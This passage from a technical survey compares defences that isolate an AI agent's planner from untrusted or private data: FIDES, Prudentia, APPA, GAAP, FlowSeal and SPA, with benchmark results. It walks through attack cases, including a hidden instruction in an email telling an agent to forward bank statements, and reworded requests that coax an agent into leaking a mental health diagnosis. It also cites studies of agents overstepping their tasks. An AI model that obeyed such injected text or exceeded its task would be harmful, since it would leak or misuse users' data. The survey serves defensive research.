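Better models also improve the unprotected agents. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August. The gap will close only if blind planners improve faster than agents that can see.

A later test suggests that they have not. *Secure-CUA* compares three designs on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, using Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaged over the three models and five runs each, unprotected agents completed 55.12% of the tasks, and agents with Foerster and colleagues' design completed 13.17%. Although these models are newer than GPT-5, the protected agents completed less than a quarter as many tasks as the unprotected ones. Part of the shortfall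 may be because nobody had tuned the planner's instructions for these websites. That would still be a problem for a general-purpose agent, which has to work on websites its developers have never seen.

Foerster and colleagues concede that data dependence remains the main limit on their design. A blind planner has to anticipate both the starting state and the ways each step might fail. When a request leaves these open, the number of branches can grow exponentially, which raises the cost and lowers the completion rate. They cite the OSWorld request "Increase font here" as an ill-defined task. Someone looking at the screen might see what "here" refers to, but the planner can't see the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues likewise attribute their same-model losses to how hard it is to anticipate what the screen will show. They propose training planners on records of computer use, so that routines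 such as dismissing a cookie notice or recovering from a failed click no longer have to be in the prompt.

Longer tasks give a planner more to anticipate. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and some change while the agent is working. In one, while the agent is filing an expense claim, a new email changes what the claim should include. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency in the records and ask the user about it. A planner that writes its whole program at the start can include a step that checks for new mail, but it would need a branch for whatever the mail might contain. Agents that can see the screen are already making progress on such work. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available points, and OpenAI has since reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

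Other designers have responded by letting the planner see part of the screen. *Secure-CUA*'s planner sees a screenshot with the untrusted regions masked and writes a new short program at each step. It completed 53.55% of the WebArena tasks, almost as many as the unprotected agents. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that keeping the planner blind makes it less useful, so they also show it the trusted parts of the screen. On one of their benchmarks, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, their agent completed 86.2% of the tasks, while CaMeL's computer-use version completed 18.5%. A stronger planner might have narrowed that gap, since blind planning depends heavily on the planner.

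Both designs still hide strangers' text, so a planner can regain most of its usefulness without reading everything. But both depend on knowing which parts of the screen a stranger could have written. *Secure-CUA* assumes the system already has this information. Seip and colleagues start with the whole screen masked and reveal only what their rules identify as trusted, so a missing rule makes the agent less useful but no less safe. But a rule that wrongly identifies text as trusted could show the planner an injection, which cannot happen if the planner sees none of the screen.

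## Opening hidden data with human approval or in a disposable branch

A planner that gets only short answers about hidden text cannot carry out instructions in that text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list from an untrusted email. The list has ten items, and each requires a consequential action, which the policy allows only in a trusted context. A quarantined model could return the number of items, but the planner can't choose its tools without reading them, so it has to open the email.

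### What inspection costs

Once the planner inspects the email, the context is untrusted, and FIDES blocks every consequential call by default. If the designer has chosen the approval setting, FIDES instead asks the user to approve each call. The agent can then finish the to-do list, but it has to interrupt the user ten times.

Inspection needs no approval if no consequential action follows it. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' test runs, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner opened three appointment descriptions and an email, then replied to the user, all without approval. But the policy does not cover replies, so an injection can still affect them. Two emails matched the search for the link, one from the service's domain and one from an AOL address. The planner opened the one from the service's domain. An injection in the appointment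 descriptions it had already read could have caused it to give the user a link from the AOL email instead.

An agent can also reduce the number of approvals it needs by reordering its work. If a task includes a payment that doesn't depend on the hidden text, the agent can make the payment first and open the text afterwards.

### What one endorsement covers

When the agent opens the email, it can instead ask the user to endorse it. If the user agrees, the program relabels the email as trusted, the planner reads it, and the context stays trusted. The agent can then complete all ten items without asking the user to approve each one.

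That one click permits far more than approving a single call would. Someone approving a payment can see the amount and the payee, but someone endorsing an email has to judge it before the planner has chosen any action. The endorsement covers every sentence in the email, however the planner interprets them. Suppose the email has an eleventh item, in tiny type at the bottom, telling the agent to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. With separate approvals, the user would get an eleventh request showing the recipient, whereas after an endorsement the agent could send the statements without asking.

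The confidentiality policy would not stop it either. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data if either the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. After a mistaken endorsement, the attacker's instructions count as trusted, so the user loses protection against both leaks and hijacking.

Kolluri and colleagues considered adding declassification, the equivalent of endorsement for private data, but decided against it. They would rather have the user approve each call, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A patient may want the agent to send a medical letter to a new dentist but not to an employer. The user can see who will get the letter when asked to approve the email, but not when asked to declassify the letter. The same objection applies less strongly to endorsement, since a user might trust a colleague's to-do list enough to let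 the agent book rooms from it but not make payments.

### Prudentia

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES designed to interrupt the user as little as possible. The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable needlessly and then be unable to act. Prudentia's planner gets each tool's policy in its description and tracks whether its own context is still trusted.

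Before opening a variable, the planner must write a short plan that explains why passing the variable on or querying the quarantined model would not be enough, and lists the consequential calls it expects to make afterwards. If it expects more than one such call, it asks the user for an endorsement. Otherwise, it opens the variable without endorsement and leaves the user to approve the call, if there is one. This seems the right choice for a single call, because both methods interrupt the user once, but approval shows the user the actual action.

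The planner has to estimate the number of calls before it reads the text, so it can choose badly. A bad choice may require extra approvals, but it does not let the model avoid the check, because the program uses the labels to determine when a call needs approval.

When Prudentia opens one variable without endorsement, it opens all the others too. Kolluri and colleagues reason that the context is already untrusted, so hiding the rest would not save any approvals. That is true for actions that need a trusted context, but it may not be true for messages, because each extra private item can reduce the set of people allowed to receive what the agent writes next.

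To compare designs, Kolluri and colleagues define two measures. Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of times the agent has to ask the user for something during its run $\tau_i$ on task $t_i$. The human-approval load is the total over the tasks that the agent completes:

$$\text{load} = \sum_{i \,:\, \tau_i \text{ completes } t_i} v(\tau_i)$$

The task completion rate at $k$, written TCR@$k$, is the share of all $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ requests each:

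$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \text{ completes } t_i \text{ and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

They argue that earlier studies made isolation look worse than it is by comparing isolated agents that could not ask for human approval with undefended agents that could take any action. An ordinary agent also has a low TCR@0, the share of tasks completed with no approvals, if its user wants to check every consequential action. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the planner, such an agent completed 70.1% of AgentDojo's tasks with unlimited approvals but only 32.8% with none. FIDES completed 53.2% with none.

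The table shows averages over five runs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks:

| Planner model | Design | Completed, unlimited approvals | Approval load | Completed, no approvals |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
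| o4-mini | Prudentia | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia asked for human approval about half as often as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks, a difference well within the variation between runs. With GPT-5, the strongest of the four models, Prudentia asked about once for every eleven tasks it completed, while FIDES asked about once for every two. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia asked three times as often as FIDES. GPT-4o is the only one of the four that is not a reasoning model, and Kolluri and colleagues find that reasoning models handle hidden variables and labels better.

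Part of the gain comes from opening fewer variables. On WASP, a benchmark in which the agent has to upvote or comment on a web post while the page contains an injection, Prudentia did not need to open any variables or ask for approval in any of the 84 test cases, and no attack succeeded. The rest comes from choosing well between endorsement and approval, which cut the load on AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks by a factor of up to 2.5.

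The load excludes failed tasks, and in most failed runs the agent kept attempting calls that the policy blocked. Kolluri and colleagues think a user would soon notice this and stop the agent. That is plausible, but those interruptions would still take the user's time. Prudentia's planning also uses many more tokens. On the office tasks with o4-mini, it sent the model about 32,400 input tokens per task, compared with 9,800 for FIDES, although most were repeated text that providers charge less for.

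### Approval fatigue

No users took part in these experiments. In the runs without attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assumed a person would approve every request. For attacks, they assumed a person would review and stop any consequential call that came from an injection. The first assumption affects only the completion rates, but the second is part of the security claim, because the agent's safety depends on the user's judgement whenever the program leaves a decision to the user.

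There is good reason to doubt that judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue, where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

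Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user, but lack of motivation probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not approve everything. An endorsement request may be more like a plan than a command, since it is rarer and gives the user something to read, but neither figure measures how people respond to endorsement requests.

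People who don't write software for a living also approve a lot. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action individually blocked only 59.6% of the seven. About a third of them let the agent read private messages or bank transactions that the task did not require. None of the seven actions was an attack, and some were fairly helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so not every approval was a mistake.

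Another group in Yan's study first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that decided on every action. Yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the other group approved 40.3%. The cause isn't clear, because Yan compared whole designs and recruited some of the rule-setting group later. But the result is a reason not to assume that people who get fewer prompts will read each one more carefully.

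Many users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31 cases, the prompts were uninformative. For example, approving the command `python3 setup.py` authorises any code in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

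Even an attentive user may lack the necessary information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that "the information needed to judge an action may not be located in the action". A payment to a new account looks the same whether the account number came from the supplier or from an attacker. With an endorsement, by contrast, the user can see the source but not the actions that will follow. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts could show the data's origin and labels, which an attacker can't change, but leave the design to future work. The prompt in Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES names the blocked tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) admits that such approvals are coarse.

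Prudentia's fewer approval requests should reduce fatigue. But Anthropic's testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking half as often would not make approval a strong defence. The main security benefit comes from tasks where the agent never has to ask. Designers could also have an automatic reviewer make the decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that this is often the only alternative commercial agents offer. It avoids fatigue, but security then depends once more on a model recognising an attack.

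### Reading in a disposable branch

APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, offers a way to read hidden text without asking the user or making the planner's context untrusted. The planner sends a temporary copy of its conversation to do the reading. They call the copy a child branch, which is different from a branch in a program. It works as follows:

1. The planner specifies the form of the answer it needs, such as a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component.
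2. The program starts a branch with a copy of the conversation so far and its label.
3. The branch reads the untrusted text, and only the branch's label changes.
4. The program checks that the branch's answer has the specified form, passes it to the planner, and discards the rest of the branch.

The answer may contain only restricted types, such as yes or no, whole numbers within a set range, choices from a fixed list, and short lists of these. The branch must start with a copied label because, if it started with a clean one, an agent that had already read a private file could open a branch and send the file from there.

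A branch can do more than the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, because it has the user's request in its context and can call tools. It could read a bug report, follow a link in it and compare the two pages before answering. The program checks the branch's calls against the branch's own label, so the usual restrictions apply if the branch reads an injection. Discarding a branch removes its text but doesn't undo its actions. If the branch has sent an email, the program keeps a record of that for later checks.

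Because a permitted answer can still be false, APPA keeps it untrusted unless the deployer has declared in advance that answers of that form count as trusted. With that one declaration, the deployer endorses all future answers of that form without seeing them. That seems reasonable for rating the severity of a bug, where a false answer does little harm, but not for deciding whether to pay an invoice.

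For the to-do list, the branch could return up to ten choices from a list of known jobs, with a number for each booking or bill. It could not return "Tell the landlord about the leak in the kitchen", because that is free text. APPA allows a branch to return free text, but the planner then has to accept the text's label, which puts it in the same position as if it had opened the email itself.

### Routes past a refusal

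An agent that has been refused may try to resolve the refusal by gathering more information. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this cannot work when the label caused the refusal, because further reading can only make the label more restrictive.

If the program won't let the agent email a report to Bob, the agent can't change that by finding a memo that says Bob has clearance. The proof follows almost directly from the way labels combine, but the result is useful to designers because it means the agent needs some other way forward. It assumes that permissions stay fixed. If someone adds Bob to the report's access list, the program may then allow the email.

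APPA therefore responds to a refusal with a list of the routes that the deployer's policy makes available. Kravchenko and colleagues' test scenarios illustrate them:

- **Complete a missing step.** The agent may send contract terms to a client only after it has logged a legal clearance.
- **Get a ruling.** An outside authority approves one exact wire transfer.
- **Transform the data.** A program removes the personal details from an employee's file and leaves only the name of her onboarding buddy.
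- **Read in a branch.** The agent handles a public forum post in a branch, then files an internal ticket from its own clean context.

If a call is refused because of the order of actions, adding the missing step can clear it, but this doesn't help if the call is refused because of the data's label. Once private or untrusted data is in the planner's context, it is too late to use a branch, and only a ruling or a transformation can clear the call. There are finitely many of these routes, so the program can search them all, and the search ends even if none would permit the call.

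A ruling can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model, within limits that the deployer sets. It applies to a single call with its exact arguments and changes no labels, so it is much narrower than Prudentia's endorsement. A person who gives rulings on the to-do list would see all ten actions, including their recipients and amounts, but would again have to answer ten requests. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future research.

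APPA can list these routes before any harm is done because it checks a call against the label the context would have afterwards. In one scenario, a single tool reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to outside lawyers. APPA adds the packet's declared label before checking, so it blocks the call. If it checked only the current label, it would allow the call, and the packet's confidential label would be added only after the email had been sent. APPA checks again when the result comes back, in case the tool returned something other than what its developer declared.

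### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark of attacks on agents, and 20 office scenarios of their own, called Bench-Corp. In half the runs, they added instructions that encouraged the agent to obey commands it found in the data. APPA completed 64.2–76.7% of the runs on AgentThreatBench and 87–91% on Bench-Corp, depending on the model and instructions. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs.

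The attacks succeeded against unprotected agents 40.0–69.2% of the time on AgentThreatBench with the added instructions and 30.0–39.5% of the time on Bench-Corp. But the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be. Kravchenko, the corresponding author, has an address at the software vendor Archestra, and the team designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms.

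The most informative test removed parts of APPA. On Bench-Corp with Luna, the full system completed 88% of the runs. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the ability to carry out the suggested routes. No attack succeeded against either reduced version. Blocking was therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the branches and routes helped the agent complete more runs.

The comparison with FIDES is less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and these left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a message only once or only to one exact recipient. On Bench-Corp, two configurations of Microsoft's version of FIDES completed 36–46% of the runs, and attacks succeeded in 26–35%.

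The evaluation of the branching system left out AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Prudentia, so the two systems have no common test. One reason is that AgentDojo's tasks usually end soon after the agent reads the untrusted text. A branch keeps the planner's context clean for later actions, so it helps little if no actions follow.

The restricted answers lowered APPA's completion rate on AgentThreatBench's poisoned-memory tasks, in which the agent has to answer the user from stored notes that an attacker may have altered. APPA completed only 17 to 29 of every 50 runs. With ordinary instructions, it completed 71 of the 150 runs across the three models, while one FIDES configuration completed all 150.

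That FIDES configuration did not check what passed from memory to the user. When the agent had instructions to obey embedded commands, 103 of 150 attacks on these tasks succeeded. Nearly half or more of APPA's failures came from three tasks in which the restricted answer was correct but lacked the exact phrase the scoring program looked for.

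## Keeping private data from the model, and remembering earlier results

Endorsement and disposable branches handle text that might hijack the planner. A date of birth is unlikely to do that, but its owner may not want it on the servers of the company that runs the model. Relabelling it as trusted doesn't change who receives it. GAAP, the system by Stanley and colleagues, therefore requires the user's permission before the agent shows a private item to its own planner.

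### A plan that refers to private data by name

GAAP's planner, which knows private items only by name, writes its plan in a small language made for the purpose. Each numbered step is either a tool call or a test that determines which step comes next. In one example, the user wants the agent to email the file `information.txt` to Alice and, if the email goes through, to complete the task described in the file. Simplified, the plan is:

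```
1. text    = read_file("information.txt")
2. address = look_up("alice_email_address")
3. sent    = send_email(to=address, body=text)
4. if sent, go to 5; otherwise go to 6
5. replan("The email went out. Complete this task.", text)
6. tell the user that the email failed
```

GAAP's interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with the item or file it came from. At step 3, `text` carries the label of `information.txt`, so the interpreter checks whether Alice is allowed to have the contents of that file.

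The label comes from the lookup, not from the planner's description of the data, which matters if an attacker controls the planner. In one of Stanley and colleagues' test attacks, an attacker plants an instruction to use the user's Social Security number wherever the agent needs a phone number. The Social Security number keeps its own label, so permission to share the phone number doesn't cover it.

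GAAP's labels also track what a plan's choices could reveal, which the explicit secrecy of FIDES does not cover. If a plan tests whether the user has diabetes and calls a different tool in each case, GAAP labels every step in both branches as dependent on the diagnosis until the branches rejoin, so either call needs permission to disclose it. Because the untaken branch is labeled too, GAAP should also resist the attack that used such a branch against CaMeL. If the user refuses permission, the call returns an error with the same label and the plan continues, since stopping could itself reveal information.

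The item names and the user's request don't have this protection. When the planner needs an item that GAAP hasn't stored, it proposes a name and the user supplies the value. The user can reject a name that would reveal the data, such as "dose of HIV medication".

### Replanning with the data in view

The planner can't plan the task in Alice's file without reading it, so step 5 ends the current plan and passes the file to the planner, which writes a new plan. The interpreter first checks whether the user has allowed the planner to have the file. If the user agrees, the planner reads the whole text, without the limits on length or type that other designs put on an answer. The same check applies to the quarantined model, which reads private text freely in the Dual LLM pattern.

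Every call in the new plan carries the file's label, because any of those calls may depend on what the planner has read. The new plan can end in another replanning step, and the labels then accumulate until the task is finished.

This can lead to permission requests that are broader than the task needs. In one of the test tasks, the agent reads a file with instructions to order a coffee from a restaurant. The order reveals little more than that someone wants a coffee. But if the planner has read the file, the order carries the file's label, and the interpreter must check whether the restaurant may have the file's contents. If the user says yes and GAAP stores the answer, the permission covers the entire file. A later plan, perhaps one influenced by an injection, could then send the restaurant the whole file without asking the user again.

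### How long a permission lasts

A permission in GAAP allows or denies disclosing one private item to one recipient. A new user starts with no permissions. GAAP prompts the user the first time a plan would send a particular item to a particular recipient, then stores the answer and applies it to every later task until the user revokes it. The user can also allow a disclosure "just once", in which case GAAP prompts them again next time.

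Revoking a permission stops future disclosures but can't take back what a recipient already has. GAAP therefore keeps a separate log of everything it has disclosed, including one-time disclosures. In Stanley and colleagues' example, an agent checks its user in for a flight and later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the passport number that the agent gave the airline. Because the log shows that the airline has the number, GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing it and checks whether the friend may have it. These labels persist across tasks, unlike those of a tracker that starts afresh each session. If the user gave the airline the number without using the agent, the log has no entry for it, and GAAP can only ask about the confirmation as a whole.

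GAAP relies on short descriptions of each tool, called annotations, that specify who receives what data. Without them, it would prompt the user for permission to share all their files with everyone reachable by email. With them, it can request permission to share only `feedback.txt` with one address. Annotations also record what a service may send back. A restaurant's reply might list the dishes ordered but never the password, so the reply doesn't need the password's label. A wrong annotation could therefore remove a label that the data needed. Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will write and check the annotations in public, as they do for widely used security software.

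GAAP has a weakness with files because it identifies them by path. A permission to show the model `notes.txt` would seem to cover whatever the user later saves under that name. The log helps only if the new contents were saved through GAAP.

### What GAAP's tests measured

Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks against each of 20 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked when a second model had to approve the agent's tool calls, and five worked against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task. None worked against GAAP, as expected from its design, so the test mostly confirms that the interpreter and the annotations for the tools used were sound.

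On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks with more unexpected steps, it did 10% worse. But neither benchmark comes with disclosure permissions, so Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, including those to the model. The planner could therefore read whatever it asked for, and the results don't show how GAAP would do for a user who wants to keep the data from the model. On the team's own 20 tasks, which did come with permissions, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent, and none of its failures happened because a disclosure it requested had to be refused.

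Some of the remaining failures came from writing instructions too early. In the password-reset task, where one of two matching emails comes from an AOL address, GAAP's plan had the quarantined model find the most recent email about the reset. The model picked the AOL one, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. In a shopping task, the plan did not allow a second attempt at checkout, presumably to avoid paying twice. The shop then required a one-time code and a retry, so the purchase never went through.

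To measure the burden on users, Stanley and colleagues ran 100 tasks in a row, made up of the original 20 and 80 variations that a language model had written:

| Requests to the user, per task | Without stored permissions | With stored permissions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All disclosures | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Disclosures through tools only | 1.9 | 0.8 |

About half of the requests were thus for permission to show data to a model. One early task produced 57 requests without stored permissions and seven with them. Four fifths of the tasks were variations on others in the set, so stored permissions could be reused more often than they might be for a real user's tasks. Stored permissions also reduce privacy, because once a user has agreed to let the model see an item, GAAP will share it with the model next time without asking.

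GAAP was also slow, taking 188 seconds per task on the two public benchmarks, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. Its model fees were 2.9 times as high, largely because the planner writes branches that never run.

### A remote planner and a local reader

Some of those requests would be unnecessary if the model that reads private text ran on the user's computer. Foerster and colleagues propose this for agents that operate a screen. A company's cloud model plans without seeing the screen, and an open model on the user's computer reads it. UI-TARS did almost as well as Claude in the reading role, so using a weaker model there need not hurt performance much.

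GAAP could support the same split. Its annotations already let the local file system handle all private data without asking, and Stanley and colleagues note that other tools could get similar permissions. A local quarantined model would be an obvious candidate. Replanning would still lead to requests, because it sends data to the planner itself, and a planner good enough for the job probably runs in the cloud.

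Running the reader locally also doesn't control where its output goes. An injection on the screen could make the local model return a private message instead of a search term, and the agent would then type the message into a website. The website would see the message, though the company that runs the planner still would not. Foerster and colleagues left security policies on the movement of data out of their version of CaMeL, so nothing in it would stop the leak.

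### Letting the model read, then checking what it sends

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* presents FlowSeal, which starts from the opposite position and allows both the agent and the company behind the model to read the user's private records. The danger is that an outsider will persuade the agent to pass them on. The attacks are ordinary requests, worded so that the agent doesn't recognise them as requests for private information. They don't use prompt injection, which the researchers leave to other defences.

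In the running example, Jane's agent holds the mental health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. Emily has three ways of getting it:

- **A shared page.** She creates a document for collaboration, fills in her own part and leaves a blank section for Jane's notes on Mark.
- **A clean-up.** She lists true and invented facts about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but whatever it leaves standing is true.
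- **Two channels.** She emails the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page contains the instruction to write up Mark's case there.

The researchers tried these on 105 scenarios, three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model. One of the defences they compared is a set of instructions that makes the agent verify who is asking and get the data owner's consent. It had stood up well to cruder tricks, such as a forged message of consent from Mark. The table gives the share of private items that leaked:

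| Attack | Instructions to seek consent | FlowSeal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forged consent | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The instructions apply when the agent receives "a request for information", and the model decides whether a message is one. FlowSeal removes that decision from the model by using a program called the interceptor, which sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call that writes or shares something. The interceptor allows anything addressed to people the data owner has approved and blocks anything addressed to people on a blocklist. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, the interceptor sends those records and the proposed output to a separate content checker. The checker is a language model that is not given the conversation, so Emily's framing reaches it only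 if the output includes it.

The researchers removed parts of FlowSeal to see what each contributed. They measured leaks with the shared-page attack, and usefulness with harmless requests such as one for general advice on supporting a co-parent:

| Version | Private items leaked | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
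| Checker always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With a checker that blocks everything, the agent could not answer any harmless requests, because every recipient in the tests was unknown and the data owners ignored requests for consent. The system is therefore usable only because the checker can approve some messages. But the proof of confidentiality holds only if the checker never wrongly answers "SAFE", and the researchers found that it sometimes misses a reworded secret. It also sometimes blocks a message that only mentions a record by name. A secret split across several innocent-looking messages might get past it too.

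The 72.4% probably overstates how useful FlowSeal is, since none of those harmless requests needed private data. In a separate test, outsiders had a legitimate reason to ask for the records and the owner was ready to consent. FlowSeal's agent shared 32.7% of the records it should have, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents under four other defences. It asked for consent less often than those agents did, and the interceptor blocks the records without consent.

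The team also tried the clean-up attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. The attack leaked 34.7% of the private items under a defence in which a model advises the agent on each disclosure, and none under FlowSeal. The team counted an item as leaked only if its exact words appeared on the page, so the test would have missed paraphrases, the checker's known weakness.

### Is FIDES open to the same attacks?

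In the FIDES loop that Costa and colleagues define, ordinary code tests each tool call against the policy and refuses to run any call that fails. The model chooses which calls to propose and which variables to open, but it can't skip the test, however Emily words her request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* wrongly states that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the language model, and concludes from this that FIDES is vulnerable to these attacks.

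Whether FIDES would stop the attacks depends on how it is set up. Suppose the label on Mark's diagnosis allows only Mark and Jane to read it, and the policy treats writing to a shared page as sending the text to everyone with access. FIDES would then refuse to put the diagnosis on a page that Emily can open, which would stop the attacks that use the shared page and the two channels. The clean-up attack is harder to stop because the agent leaks information by deleting entries. The policy would have to treat deletion as a way of sending information, which a designer could easily overlook. The FlowSeal team did not test FIDES, saying that Microsoft's code didn't fit their benchmarks.

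A better objection to FIDES is that once Jane's agent has read the diagnosis, everything it writes carries the diagnosis's label, so the confidentiality policy would also refuse a message giving Emily general advice. FlowSeal's checker is designed to allow such messages. FIDES could avoid the problem by keeping the diagnosis in a variable, though in its AgentDojo tests it hid only untrusted data this way.

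### What a follow-up request needs

So far each request has stood alone, but people also make requests that depend on earlier ones, such as "send that to Alice too". An ordinary agent finds what "that" refers to in its conversation history. Showing this history to an isolated planner is a problem, because an email it was not allowed to read during an earlier request is still unsafe for it to read later.

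*SPA* offers a way to refer to old results without rereading them. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. For every step that will produce a result, it also writes down why the step is there and what the result will represent. When the plan has run, the program stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description made up of the planner's notes and the format of the data. Later planners see only the description. If the user first asked for a summary of an invoice from a company called Acme, the next planner might see something like this:

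```
reference: result_2
purpose:   "Summarise the invoice for the user"
meaning:   "A short summary of the latest Acme invoice"
format:    { summary: text }
source:    request 1
```

That is enough to work out what "that" refers to. The new plan contains a step that retrieves `result_2`, and the program fetches the text while the plan is running. In symbols, if $a$ is the stored result and $x$ the variable that receives it, then

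$$\lambda(x) = \Sigma_\lambda(a) \sqcup pc$$

where $\Sigma_\lambda(a)$ is the label saved with the result and $pc$ is again the label of the control context. An attacker's account number in Monday's invoice is therefore still untrusted when the user asks on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the program rejects the payment plan before it starts.

SPA would also reject the plan for a genuine invoice. It has no endorsement, and it checks all of a tool's arguments against a single standard. If the email tool requires trusted input, even the request "send that to Alice too" fails, because the summary being sent came from a stranger's email. FIDES avoids this by checking the recipient and the message separately, which *SPA* lists as future work.

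### What the planner learns from one request to the next

SPA's planner receives the user's earlier requests along with the descriptions. Neither contains text from a tool result, because the planner wrote the descriptions before the results existed, using only trusted inputs. A description therefore records what the planner was trying to fetch, which may differ from what it got. If a search for the Acme invoice returned a forgery, the stored description would still read "the latest Acme invoice".

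A little information about the hidden data can still get through. The program stores results only after a request has run successfully, and a tool error or a badly formed value ends the run. The next planner may therefore infer from a missing result that something went wrong, and a hostile document might be able to cause such a failure. The larger gap is probably the user, who reads the agent's replies and may repeat part of one in the next request, which SPA trusts entirely.

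SPA's planner normally also sees the names and descriptions of the installed tools, which a malicious tool maker could have written. A stricter mode hides these and has a model invent the tools the task seems to need, then matches the invented tools to installed ones. About three quarters of the runs in that mode failed at the matching step, so it is hardly usable yet.

To test memory, the researchers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests, in which later ones depend on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and compared SPA with a version whose planner could read the stored values:

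| Version | Original tasks completed | Conversations completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner reads stored values, no policy | not tested | 65.9% |
| Planner reads descriptions, no policy | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Planner reads descriptions, policy enforced | 29.0% | 35.3% |

Hiding the old results lowered performance by 3.4 percentage points, while enforcing the policy on what the agent did with them lowered it by 27.2. The descriptions seem to have been good enough for the agent to find the results it needed. When an earlier request had stored the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the policy and 89.9% with it. Most of the loss came from the plans that the program blocked, about 45% of the total, typically because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input.

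Hiding the values reduced task completion only slightly overall because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. With the values in view, the planner completed 13 of the 16 banking conversations instead of nine, but only ten of the 20 travel conversations instead of 14. Two of the travel failures were badly formatted plans. Each version attempted each conversation once without an attack, so some of the difference is surely chance. The gain in banking is at least plausible, since a planner that can read an amount or an account number has fewer chances to make a mistake.

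Showing the planner earlier results barely helped attackers in these tests. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs when the planner could read the values and in 0.3% when it could not. But the injections came from AgentDojo, whose attacks aim to redirect the current task. None was written to be stored and take effect during a later request, and *SPA* acknowledges that its tests provide little evidence about attackers who plan for that.

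## What isolation costs in completed tasks

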